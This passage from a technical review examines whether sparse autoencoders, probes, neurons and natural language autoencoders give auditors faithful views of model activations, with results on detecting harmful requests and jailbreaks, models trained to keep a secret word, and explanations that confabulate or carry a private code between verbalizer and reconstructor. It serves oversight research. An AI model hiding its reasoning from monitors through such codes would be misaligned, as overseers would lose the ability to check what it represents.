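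Deshpande proves that two SAEs can have the same L0 and reconstruction error but preserve different information. In the simplest example, activations have two entries. One reconstruction damages the first and the other damages the second, so each is better for a different probe.

The usual training loss also cares too much about large variations. If *s* measures how much activations vary along some direction and *c* is the strength of the probe's regularization, then leaving the direction out costs:

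- *s* in reconstruction error
- (*s* / (*s* + *c*))² in average readout distortion

If *c* = 1 and two directions have *s* = 100 and *s* = 1, reconstruction error makes the first 100 times as important as the second. Readout distortion makes it only about four times as important, because a probe can already read a strong signal well without it being any stronger. If there is room for only one direction, keeping the first is still better by both measures. To keep the second instead, a researcher using readout distortion would have to give it about four times the weight, which requires knowing in advance which signals to protect. In a test on artificial data, weighting a chosen family of weak signals this way reduced their distortion by 25%, with no visible loss in reconstruction.

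On GPT-2, adding a term for readout distortion to the training objective reduced that distortion by 10.6–11.4% and left reconstruction error almost unchanged. The model's predictions on ordinary text were also slightly closer to its original predictions, but accuracy fell by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points on a task like the one with Anna and Ben. In a separate test on another model, probes limited to five features did slightly worse. So preserving information for new probes, preserving the model's own behavior and collecting a concept into a few features are different goals, and low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee any of them.

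### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues tested SAEs on a task closer to oversight, recognizing from a model's activations that a user wants help with something harmful. They expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar data because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features has fewer ways to rely on coincidences in its training examples than an ordinary probe, which can use every entry of the activation.

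The training set had 4,046 examples, and the test set had 3,850 examples from other sources. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's refusals) to make the task harder, and the jailbreaks in the test set differed from those in the training set. Some harmful-looking requests were also made harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.

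The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar data. A classifier using the single best SAE feature could not fit the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Ordinary probes fitted to the activations rebuilt by the SAEs also did worse than probes fitted to the originals, so the SAEs had lost some of the relevant information.

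The SAEs also helped the researchers find a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the two groups responded to question marks, which led the researchers to realize that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and similar clues before the comparison, which also helped the ordinary probe. The comparison was therefore slightly unfair to SAEs, though other methods might have found the same clues.

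Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar result on a wide variety of detection tasks under difficult conditions. SAEs sometimes won on individual datasets, but researchers can't know in advance which ones, so the team also tested whether adding SAEs to a toolkit of simpler methods helped. It gave no consistent improvement. Kantamneni and Engels had first published more favorable results, under a title saying that SAE probing was good for "absolutely something", but later reported that the results had become "substantially more negative" after they tried stronger alternatives. For example, SAEs had seemed to help when evidence was spread over many tokens, but a probe that learns which tokens to attend to removed most of that advantage. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they also warn that reconstruction loss may be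 a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

Some results favor SAEs. Smith and colleagues mention that Anthropic researchers found SAEs slightly better at detecting misuse related to biology. Goodfire, an interpretability company, lists a project that put SAE probes into production at the Japanese company Rakuten to detect personal data. But Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research in which ordinary probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception, a task that is probably closer to what an auditor needs.

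### Was this a fair test?

Interpretability researcher Sam Marks replied that these experiments don't really test whether SAEs find the right concepts. Even a perfect SAE might not beat an ordinary probe, because a classifier that uses a few sensible concepts won't necessarily generalize better. Marks also argued that a probe used only as a classifier isn't interpretability. If such a probe works well enough for a task, then the task didn't require interpretability, which counts against other interpretability tools as much as against SAEs.

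One of the DeepMind researchers answered that detecting harmful intent matters in its own right, and that a small gap would have been acceptable but a large one suggests that SAEs failed to find the concept. Both positions seem partly right, because the experiments are good evidence about which detector to use but weaker evidence about whether an SAE describes the model correctly. The model may not have a single concept that matches the researchers' labels.

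A commenter on the same post made this last point with an invented concept, "schmarmful intent", which matches the benchmark's definition of harm 98% of the time. If the model uses this concept, an SAE that finds it will do worse on the benchmark than a probe fitted to the official labels. But an auditor would learn more from the SAE about what the model is likely to do.

Marks thinks SAEs are more promising where the right labels don't exist. In the test with professors and nurses, no probe could have learned to separate profession from gender using the biased training data, but someone who can read the SAE's features can switch off those about gender. Deleting gendered words also worked well, and Marks accepts this as a sign that the task was easier than it seemed.

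### Why a probe can detect without explaining

The success of probes shows that a method can be useful while reconstructing very little of an activation. Suppose an activation has 768 entries, each varying randomly with a variance of 1. The model also adds 3 to one entry when a request is harmful and subtracts 3 when it is harmless, and half of the requests are harmful. A probe that checks whether this entry is positive will be right about 99.9% of the time. Someone rebuilding the activation from the probe's score could recover that entry but would have to guess the average for the other 767, for an FVE of about 0.013. An SAE that rebuilt everything except that entry would have an FVE of about 0.987, but its reconstruction would be no better than chance for detecting harmful requests.

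The probe's weights don't necessarily explain anything either. Suppose one entry equals a signal for harm plus some noise, and a second contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first, which leaves only the signal. Half of its weight is then on an entry that has nothing to do with harm, so the weights would mislead an auditor who took them as a description of how the model represents harm.

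By the earlier calculation, a probe's 768 weights take only 5,376 bits, the same as a single entry in an SAE's dictionary. In this case, the shortest tool is also the best detector, even though it reconstructs almost nothing and doesn't explain the model's reasoning. If the probe flags an activation, the auditor learns that the activation resembles the harmful examples, but still has to find out why.

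### Does anyone need a dictionary?

The recent findings about neurons raise the possibility that SAEs solve a smaller problem than researchers thought. Cammarata revisited InceptionV1, an early image model with a famous neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape they share. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer had seemed readable, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

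If neurons are readable, they have some clear advantages over SAE features. They don't require training a dictionary, and a neuron is certainly part of the model, whereas an SAE feature might be an artifact of the wrong L0. Using neurons as the dictionary also adds no description length for anyone who already has the model, because the model's weights specify what each neuron writes. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons could steer models about as well as trained methods and detected harmful text better than keyword search did.

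The main disadvantage is length. In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, 320 of 4,096 neurons per layer had to stay active. By the formula used for SAEs, with 8 bits for each neuron's strength and 12 to identify it, these neurons take 6,400 bits per token per layer. This is about a fifth of the bits needed to send all 4,096 values, but still far more than anyone could read. Some facts are also spread over many neurons, so an auditor might have to read a large group to understand one fact.

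Researchers also haven't settled how readable neurons are. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) measured readability with a test on which guessing scores 0.5. Neurons in an ordinary small transformer scored 0.565, while those in a model built to let few neurons fire at once scored 0.866. An ordinary model as wide as the sparse one scored 0.667, so the improvement came mostly from sparsity. The low scores for ordinary neurons may partly reflect the method, in which a fairly weak language model wrote each label from the texts that activated the neuron most. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, which could make many neurons easier to describe.

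Critics quoted in the news report are more doubtful. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), interpretability is partly meant to anticipate problems in unexpected situations, and a neuron that looks simple on ordinary text may not be simple in those situations. The same concern applies to SAEs.

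SAE benchmarks should therefore include neurons as a standard comparison. *SAEBench* did compare its SAEs with single entries of the activations, which scored 0.65 on sparse probing, well below every SAE. But each entry is a sum of outputs from many parts of the model, not the output of a single neuron, so beating these entries doesn't show that an SAE is better than the model's own neurons.

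## Text explanations trained to rebuild activations

An NLA turns each activation directly into a few short paragraphs of English, so nobody has to label features or neurons first. Because its training rewards only reconstruction, it is a good test of whether explanations with high reconstruction fidelity also meet the other criteria.

Sviatoslav Chalnev and Anthropic's researchers developed the method independently. Chalnev's *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026), an interim report, describes outputs that are often plausible but are usually guesses about the surrounding text rather than good descriptions of the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published a much larger version two months later, in May.

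### How an NLA works

Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the model under study. Training goes like this:

1. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt asking it to describe an activation. At one point in the prompt, the researchers insert the activation itself where the numbers for a word would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five snippets of text.
2. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the verbalizer's text, and a simple linear step turns its own activation at the last token into a guess at the original.
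3. A copy of a language model has never seen an activation in place of a word, so at first it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 passages cut off at random points and asked which features a language model would use to predict the next words. They trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.
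4. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, does the rest. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that score best. The reconstructor meanwhile learns from the same texts.

The reward is the squared error with a minus sign, where *x* is the activation and *x̂* is the version rebuilt from the text:

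reward = −‖*x* − *x̂*‖²

Training also penalizes the KL divergence between the verbalizer's current word choices and those it learned in the warm start, which makes the text less likely to drift away from readable English.

FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. It rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain takes much more training than the last. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

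### What the reward leaves out

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so an NLA could score well and still be useless to a reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code, or the verbalizer could copy the passage. The first is a real risk, because in some early runs without a warm start, the text degenerated into garbage while FVE kept rising.

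The researchers checked the finished NLAs for a private code by shuffling the snippets, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. But this doesn't show that the words are true. If an NLA wrote "a recipe for lemon cake" for an activation that represented a loan applicant's overstated income, the French translation would be wrong in the same way.

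Copying is harder to dismiss. The Claude NLAs can't copy whole passages, because they write fewer than 500 tokens and the passages are longer, but a few copied words can be enough to rebuild much of an activation. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of each passage, and it reached an FVE of 0.64 on an 8-billion-parameter model. An auditor already has those tokens, so an explanation that copied them could achieve a respectable score without telling the auditor anything new.

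*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) compares NLA explanations to a model's written reasoning. It argues that in both cases people treat text trained to accompany a process as a report on that process.

NLA explanations do fairly well on description length. Bazzani and Mossing capped theirs at 150 tokens, which is at most 2,600 bits with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. The activation itself takes about 28,700 bits, at 7 bits for each of its 4,096 numbers. However, decoding the explanation also requires the reconstructor, which has billions of parameters. Nobody can check how each phrase affects the reconstruction by adding up directions, as they could with an SAE.

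A small length penalty made the explanations from an NLA for a model of the same size about 40% shorter and reduced FVE by only 0.015. With the largest penalty, the text usually shrank to a few words repeated from the end of the passage. Those words are efficient for reconstruction but the least useful to an auditor. Penalizing length can therefore remove padding, but too large a penalty also removes the content that would interest an auditor.

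### How much of the text is false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's explanation of the activation at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit words to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", although the intervention worked cleanly only about half the time. The original explanation also quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that was not in the prompt.

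This mixture is typical. To measure it, the researchers ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had a smaller Claude model check each claim that the text could confirm or refute. Zhang and Turner (2026) report in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* that 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% about named entities and 24% about details. Most false claims were at least related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the explanation named a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

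The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims recurring at several tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, therefore recommends reading for themes and confirming findings by other methods. This advice is sensible, but the evidence for it covers only claims about the input, while an auditor mostly wants to know how the model interpreted the input. A systematic bias in the verbalizer could also produce the same false claim at every token.

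Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. One test gave a language model only the explanation and asked it to pick the passage's real continuation from ten candidates. Another compared every claim with the passage:

| Model | Right continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
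| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

So an explanation can be very informative even when the text doesn't support most of its claims. One of Lek and colleagues' examples suggests how. The passage gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation included "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three names are wrong, but they correctly indicate that the passage is about someone's real name, and they sound a little like the right one.

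*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* (2026), a forum post about a 27-billion-parameter model, has more direct evidence that false details help the reconstructor. About 90% of the specific names, numbers and quotations in the explanations had no support in the input. Replacing them with others of the same type lowered FVE by 0.219 on average, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by only 0.072. (Falsifying just one claim has very little effect, as *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* found.)

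Researchers disagree about whether training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while writing quality declined. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found that confabulation and writing defects both grew as FVE rose. They combined the two into one index, which correlated with FVE at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 for the three models. Any two quantities that rise steadily during training will be highly correlated, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. But they are hard to reconcile with the hope that better reconstruction will eventually eliminate the false claims.

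Usefulness rose over the same period. Lek and colleagues tested this with pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They measured how much more probability a reader model assigned to the correct answer when given the right explanation instead of the other text's. The probability was typically about 2 to 3 times as high after the warm start and 3 to 11 times as high a few hundred updates later. Fidelity also improved, but truthfulness and readability got worse.

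### Starting from false guesses

The warm start matters because Claude is given only the text, not the activations, so its descriptions of them are guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their prompt is deliberately leading and inevitably introduces unknown biases. Zhang and Turner tested how much these guesses affect the finished NLA in a project for the summer 2026 session of MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. They used Anthropic's code and Qwen2.5 7B, but fewer documents.

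Their first two experiments were controls, and the results were encouraging. In one, they ended every summary with the Roman senator Cato's line "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed". After the warm start, the verbalizer added this to every explanation, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of 780 steps. In the other, Claude wrote affection for Carthage into the summaries themselves, with phrases like "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". After 100 steps, only 9% of explanations mentioned Carthage. By the end, 2 in 1,000 did, and those showed no affection for it.

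Zhang and Turner think the 150-token limit explains this. Words about Carthage don't help the reconstructor, and they take up space that other words could use. If so, a length limit does some good, because it makes training remove opinions unrelated to the activation.

It doesn't remove falsehoods that are useful. In the main experiment, Zhang and Turner asked Claude for nonsense that was related to the text but entirely false. For an advertisement about Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. They then trained one NLA from these guesses and another from ordinary ones, and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the claims. "Plausible" here means true of the text:

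| | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FVE of the reconstructor, given Claude's own text | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE of the finished NLA | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims in the finished NLA | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in FVE but left a roughly tenfold gap in plausibility. It also made the ordinary NLA's explanations less truthful than they were after the warm start.

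Zhang and Turner offer two explanations. The first is that a few true words supply most of the information the reconstructor needs. Even when Claude was told to write only falsehoods, it almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An NLA trained only on the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the final token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The second explanation is that the false claims vary with the text in a consistent way, so the reconstructor can learn what each one indicates. Both explanations could easily be true.

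A later variant started the verbalizer on exact copies of the last 64 tokens of each passage instead of summaries. A reconstructor that received the real tokens reached 0.81, but the verbalizer was bad at producing them, and the two together reached only 0.19 after the warm start, compared with 0.35 for an ordinary NLA. Reinforcement learning raised their score to 0.67. The verbalizer's text then read like an imitation of the passage. For a text about paleo recipes, it wrote about a paleo cookbook and rambled until it reached "macaroni and macaron", which ended on the correct last token. This was a quick experiment, so the small difference from 0.70 may not mean anything.

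Summaries, falsehoods and imitations therefore all ended up with nearly the same FVE. This result comes from one model with 7 billion parameters, but a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a high FVE guarantees true text. It can't show how often the NLA of a much larger model confabulates. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than Zhang and Turner's (0.61), but its claims were true far more often. That comparison is rough because the judges and texts differed, but Lek and colleagues' rates also suggest that 7-billion-parameter models are an unusually bad case. Someone auditing a model wouldn't deliberately start from false guesses, so the realistic worry is a subtler bias in the warm start, which FVE would be just as unlikely to reveal.

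These judgments are also limited because they compare the explanation with the text, not with what the model represents. Zhang and Turner therefore call claims "implausible" rather than "false." A model could in principle mistake a baking recipe for something about dogs, and an explanation that mentioned dogs would then be faithful.

### When more training stops helping

Bazzani and Mossing tested usefulness more directly, with tasks that resemble parts of an audit. They trained NLAs for Qwen3 8B and scored them throughout training on tests like these:

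- **Hidden knowledge.** Can a reader of the explanations tell a blog author's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language?
- **Misleading hints.** The model sees 30 questions with the right answer marked and then one with a wrong answer marked. If it gets the last one wrong, was the hint to blame?
- **Secret words.** Does the explanation reveal a word that the model was trained to keep secret?
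- **Mental arithmetic.** Does it mention a plausible method for a math problem that the model answers without writing out any steps?

The explanations contained information. Qwen identified the age group, period or native language better from NLA text than from the document itself for almost all of the 32 ways of asking.

All the scores rose sharply in the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, scores for secret words kept improving for most of the 500 steps, while those for hints and authors' ages stayed flat. Scores for book periods and math methods fell, even though the reconstruction reward was still improving. These are averages over 12 training runs, three random starts for each of four NLA designs, so one unlucky run can't account for the decline.

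Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons why useful information might fail to appear:

- The activation may not contain it. The hint test asks what the model would have done without the hint, which its activations may say little about. Authors' ages may be similar, since even Claude Opus 4.8 is much worse at inferring them from the text than it is at inferring periods or native languages.
- The activation may contain it, but the reward doesn't favor it. Mentioning a math method may improve reconstruction less than repeating some of the text, so longer training replaces one with the other.
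- The reward may favor it, but the verbalizer hasn't learned to express it yet. This would fit the secret words, which kept improving.

The second matters most for choosing between criteria. It is also the natural explanation for the scores that fell, though Bazzani and Mossing didn't test it separately. A developer should probably use tests like these, rather than FVE, to decide when to stop training.

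Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had reported more encouraging results: for three Claude models, scores on five tests generally improved along with FVE. The gains were sometimes small, such as from 83% to 86% on one set of questions for Opus 4.6. Comparisons between the models support FVE less, because the Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE throughout but did best on four of the five tests. A language model with the full input could probably have done well on all five, so the tests may be poor at detecting the loss of information that only the activation reveals.

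It isn't known whether the Claude NLAs would show the same decline. Bazzani and Mossing used one 8-billion-parameter model, and some of their tests depend on its weaknesses. Opus 4.8 can infer a book's period or a writer's native language from the text far better than Qwen can, which leaves less for an NLA to reveal. The tests with misleading hints would work on any model that sometimes follows such hints. The study shows that reconstruction and usefulness can move in opposite directions within one training run, but not when this would happen in a larger model or which kinds of information would be lost first.

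### Rewarding true claims

If the reward ignores truth, an obvious fix is to add truth to the reward. Bazzani and Mossing took three NLAs that had finished their 500 steps and trained them for 50 more with Opus 4.8 as a fact-checker. It compared each explanation with the passage and with several continuations that the model might write, and gave a score *s* from 1 to 9. The addition to the reward was:

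bonus = 0.0213 × (*s* − 5) / 4

A perfect score therefore adds 0.0213, and the worst subtracts the same amount. The researchers chose this size so that fact-checking would account for about half the variation in the reward. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. The NLAs became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had added to the model's activations, but there was no other meaningful loss.

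Fact-checking throughout training worked less well, because the text became vague. For a passage about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA invented connections to Berkeley and to Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with fact-checking throughout described an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting", which is true but very uninformative. Brief fact-checking made the text only slightly vaguer.

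The forum post on the 27-billion-parameter model used a cruder check, the share of names, numbers and similar details in the explanation that also appear in the source. Over 800 steps this share rose from 12.4% to 41.7%, while FVE barely changed (0.413 to 0.419). Language-model judges preferred the new explanations 84% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning had more than doubled FVE, but the judges preferred its output to the earlier text only 55% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. A false explanation can pass the check, since "Mike is dead" passes if the source says that Mike is alive. The result is still good evidence that an NLA can become more accurate about its input without losing fidelity.

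It is less clear whether the verbalizer also becomes more accurate about the model. Bazzani and Mossing's fact-checker ignored anything it couldn't check, including claims about the model's inner state, so these were neither rewarded nor penalized. Because the text has limited length, that could push the verbalizer towards describing the passage, which the auditor can read anyway. Their other tests showed little sign of this after 50 steps, but longer training might produce it.

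Lek and colleagues avoid fact-checking for a similar reason and change the reconstruction task instead. Activations in these NLAs are scaled to length 1. If *μ* is the average of all the activations that would get the same explanation, then the lowest average error a reconstructor can achieve is:

lowest error = 2 − 2‖*μ*‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right still average to zero. The lowest possible error is 2 with or without the explanation, so the explanation doesn't increase the usual reward. Lek and colleagues' method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to denoise. If the noisy copy shows only that the activation points either right or up, the reconstructor can use "horizontal" to infer that it points right. The new reward for the word is about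 1 bit, which matches the information it contains.

Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness. Compared with ordinary NLAs that the team trained on the same models, it reduced the share of unsupported claims from 83.7% to 71.9% for Qwen, from 77.8% to 60.8% for Gemma, and from 81.3% to 72.8% for Apertus, an open model from Switzerland. It also produced fewer writing defects. But most claims were still unsupported, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that even this richer reward doesn't guarantee that the claims are supported by the text or faithful to the model's computation.

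## Tests of single claims in text explanations

An auditor usually acts on one sentence of an NLA's output, such as "the model suspects a test". But FVE scores the whole explanation, and confabulation rates are averages over many claims. To test directly whether a good score supports a particular sentence, an auditor can change that sentence and see whether the score falls.

### Changing one claim at a time

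Dingeto, in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, did this with the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5 7B. The flip test works like this:

1. The verbalizer explains an activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from the explanation.
2. A language model changes one specific claim in the explanation and leaves everything else alone.
3. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from the edited text.
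4. If the score drops by more than a set threshold, the claim counts as grounded, meaning that the reconstruction depends on it.

The score is a rescaled cosine similarity:

normalized reconstruction = (similarity to the right activation − chance) / (1 − chance)

A score of 0 is no better than chance, defined as the average similarity between reconstructions and the wrong activations, and a score of 1 is perfect. The explanations scored 0.84 on web text, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

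Dingeto calls the 2% a lower bound because reconstruction is an insensitive measure. In one control, the activation definitely encoded a topic, but reconstruction scores identified it only 28% of the time. The flip test therefore probably misses many claims that do reflect the activation.

Details could also matter together without mattering separately. The drop of 0.219 in FVE that the forum post reported after replacing every name, number and quotation could come from fifteen details that each cost about 0.015, none of which would pass even the lowest threshold. (The two studies used different models and scores, so this is only an illustration.)

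The result also depends on careful editing. One language model that Dingeto tried as an editor changed the intended claim and nothing else in 68.4% of cases. Most of its bad edits rewrote too much, which inflated the share of grounded claims about sevenfold. The editor used for the 2% figure got 99.3% of its edits right.

Most of the score seems to come from the general topic. Paraphrasing the explanations lowered the score only from 0.84 to 0.75, but masking the content words lowered it to 0.04. Probes trained on the activations recovered specific facts only about a third as well as the topic. Many of the details therefore may not be in the activation, at least in a form that a linear probe can read, in which case a verbalizer that states them has to guess.

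This makes the problem hard to fix by changing only the verbalizer. Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding it for grounded claims. Both raised the training score, mainly because the verbalizer merged and repackaged its sentences, but neither improved the flip test results. Generating five explanations and keeping the most truthful one lowered the share of false claims only from 74.7% to 68.8%.

### False words that carry information

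In the flip test on Qwen, the reconstructor made little use of the details. It can also rely on details that are false. To study this, Dingeto trained small transformers on made-up stories, each with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The NLA read an activation from a point after the name, place and object had appeared but before the activity and ending, so Dingeto knew exactly what the activation could contain.

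In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, and she later juggled and found a bead. The NLA's explanation scored 0.94:

| Word in the explanation | True word | Drop in score when changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depends on three false words and hardly at all on the one true word. "Paint" is the strangest case because the story had not yet mentioned any activity. Training had apparently made the word a signal for something else between the verbalizer and the reconstructor. Dingeto calls such wording a private code and found codes in all five standard training runs.

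Dingeto exposed coded claims by training a second reconstructor that had never seen the first pair's explanations and repeating the flip test with it. For the coded parts of the story, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded. If the second reconstructor had simply been worse, the share for true claims would have fallen too.

It's less clear whether released NLAs use private codes. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï had an outside model reword explanations from the Qwen NLA. The typical rewording moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as swapping in an explanation of a different conversation would. Denamganaï concludes that the NLA doesn't rely on a private dialect. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but not against codes like the one in the lemon-cake example, where a false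 meaning survives rewording.

Swapping reconstructors is a better test. Denamganaï cites work by Audrey Anurin in which one model's reconstructor could use another model's explanations, but with a loss equal to 20–60% of the gains from reinforcement learning. That loss could come partly from private codes and partly from differences between the models. Training an independent reconstructor for the same model would separate the two causes, but it would require explanations that researchers know to be true, which nobody has for a real language model.

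### Recognizing an activation and describing it

Denamganaï argues that single claims have weak support because of how NLAs learn. An auditor has to decide between conflicting accounts of the same activation, but training never involves such a comparison.

To test this, Denamganaï used the Qwen NLA on 40 real conversations, with the reconstructor in place of the auditor. The reconstructor turned each candidate account into an activation, and the account whose activation was closer to the real one was chosen. This is easier than a human auditor's task, because a human never sees the real activation in a form they can compare with the accounts.

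The NLA's own explanation beat explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had a language model write versions of the explanation with a single claim changed, and kept those that a second check confirmed had a different meaning. The original beat these versions only 60.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

One rival explanation differed from the original only in replacing "trademark" with "copyright". On average, such a change increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, so rewording a true explanation raised the error about 30 times as much as making one of its claims false.

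The 60.2% comes from 35 conversations, because some had no usable rival. Its standard error is 6.7 percentage points, and its 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%. This is enough to show that telling rivals apart is much harder for this NLA than recognizing an activation, but not whether it can tell rivals apart better than chance. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 400 conversations. There is some sign of a real effect, since the original won only 48–51% of comparisons against versions with one word swapped mechanically.

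The result also comes from one checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model, so it's weak evidence about the NLAs that Anthropic uses on Claude.

A bigger problem is that Denamganaï assumes the NLA's original explanation is true. Lek and colleagues found support in the source text for few of this NLA's claims, so many comparisons may have been between two false claims. If only half of the original claims were true and the reconstructor guessed on the rest, 60.2% overall would mean about 70% on the true ones. But 60.2% could also be too high, because training favors wording that helps the reconstructor, so the original might win even when it is false.

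The reconstructor's output may also contain information that cosine similarity misses. Denamganaï trained a small classifier on that output to tell original explanations from ones with superficial changes. It scored 0.903, compared with 0.533 for cosine similarity. Nobody has yet tested the classifier on rival explanations that contain false claims.

All of these claims concern the conversation, which the auditor can read. Claims about what the model is doing may be harder to test. Šekrst and Geld give the example of an explanation that says an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The claim about words may be enough to identify the activation. If someone replaced the second claim with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the new words changed the reconstruction,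 whether or not the new claim was true.

Šekrst and Geld support their philosophical argument with an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who removed claims from explanations one at a time. Removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, and removing false claims related to the text hurt it more than removing unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld take this to mean that the reconstruction score rewards closeness to the topic rather than truth, and that true claims do best because they are usually closest. The trends were noisy, and the experiment covered only claims about the text.

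Šekrst and Geld suggest testing a claim about the model by editing the claim and steering the model with the resulting change in the reconstruction, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with the planned rabbit rhyme. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the score gives the claim no support. If it does, the auditor can check whether the model's behavior changes as the claim predicts. This is a sensible test, though success might show only that the activation influences the behavior. A model that acts differently after someone changes "rewarded" to "penalized" may hold a belief about rewards, or it may just respond to the new word as it would to an instruction.

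### Is the verbalizer only rewriting the text?

A verbalizer could pass many tests just by restating the text the model was reading. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, say that this problem, known as text inversion, makes such tools hard to evaluate. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations. According to Denamganaï, Anurin found that released NLAs largely summarize their input. Bazzani and Mossing cite an experiment in which several activation-reading tools, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behavior.

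The best evidence that NLAs do more than this comes from models fine-tuned to hint at a word without ever saying it. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, made three such versions of each of four open models, one each for "moon", "ship" and "snow". They then applied the NLAs released for the original models, without retraining them.

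The researchers gave all three versions the same prompts, none of which contained the secret words. The explanations of each version named that version's secret word at 12–25% of positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. A tool that only rewrote the prompts would have produced the same explanations for all three.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and had the verbalizer describe the difference. This revealed the secret word for most of the models they tested. The most informative positions came before the user's message, where the text is the same in every conversation.

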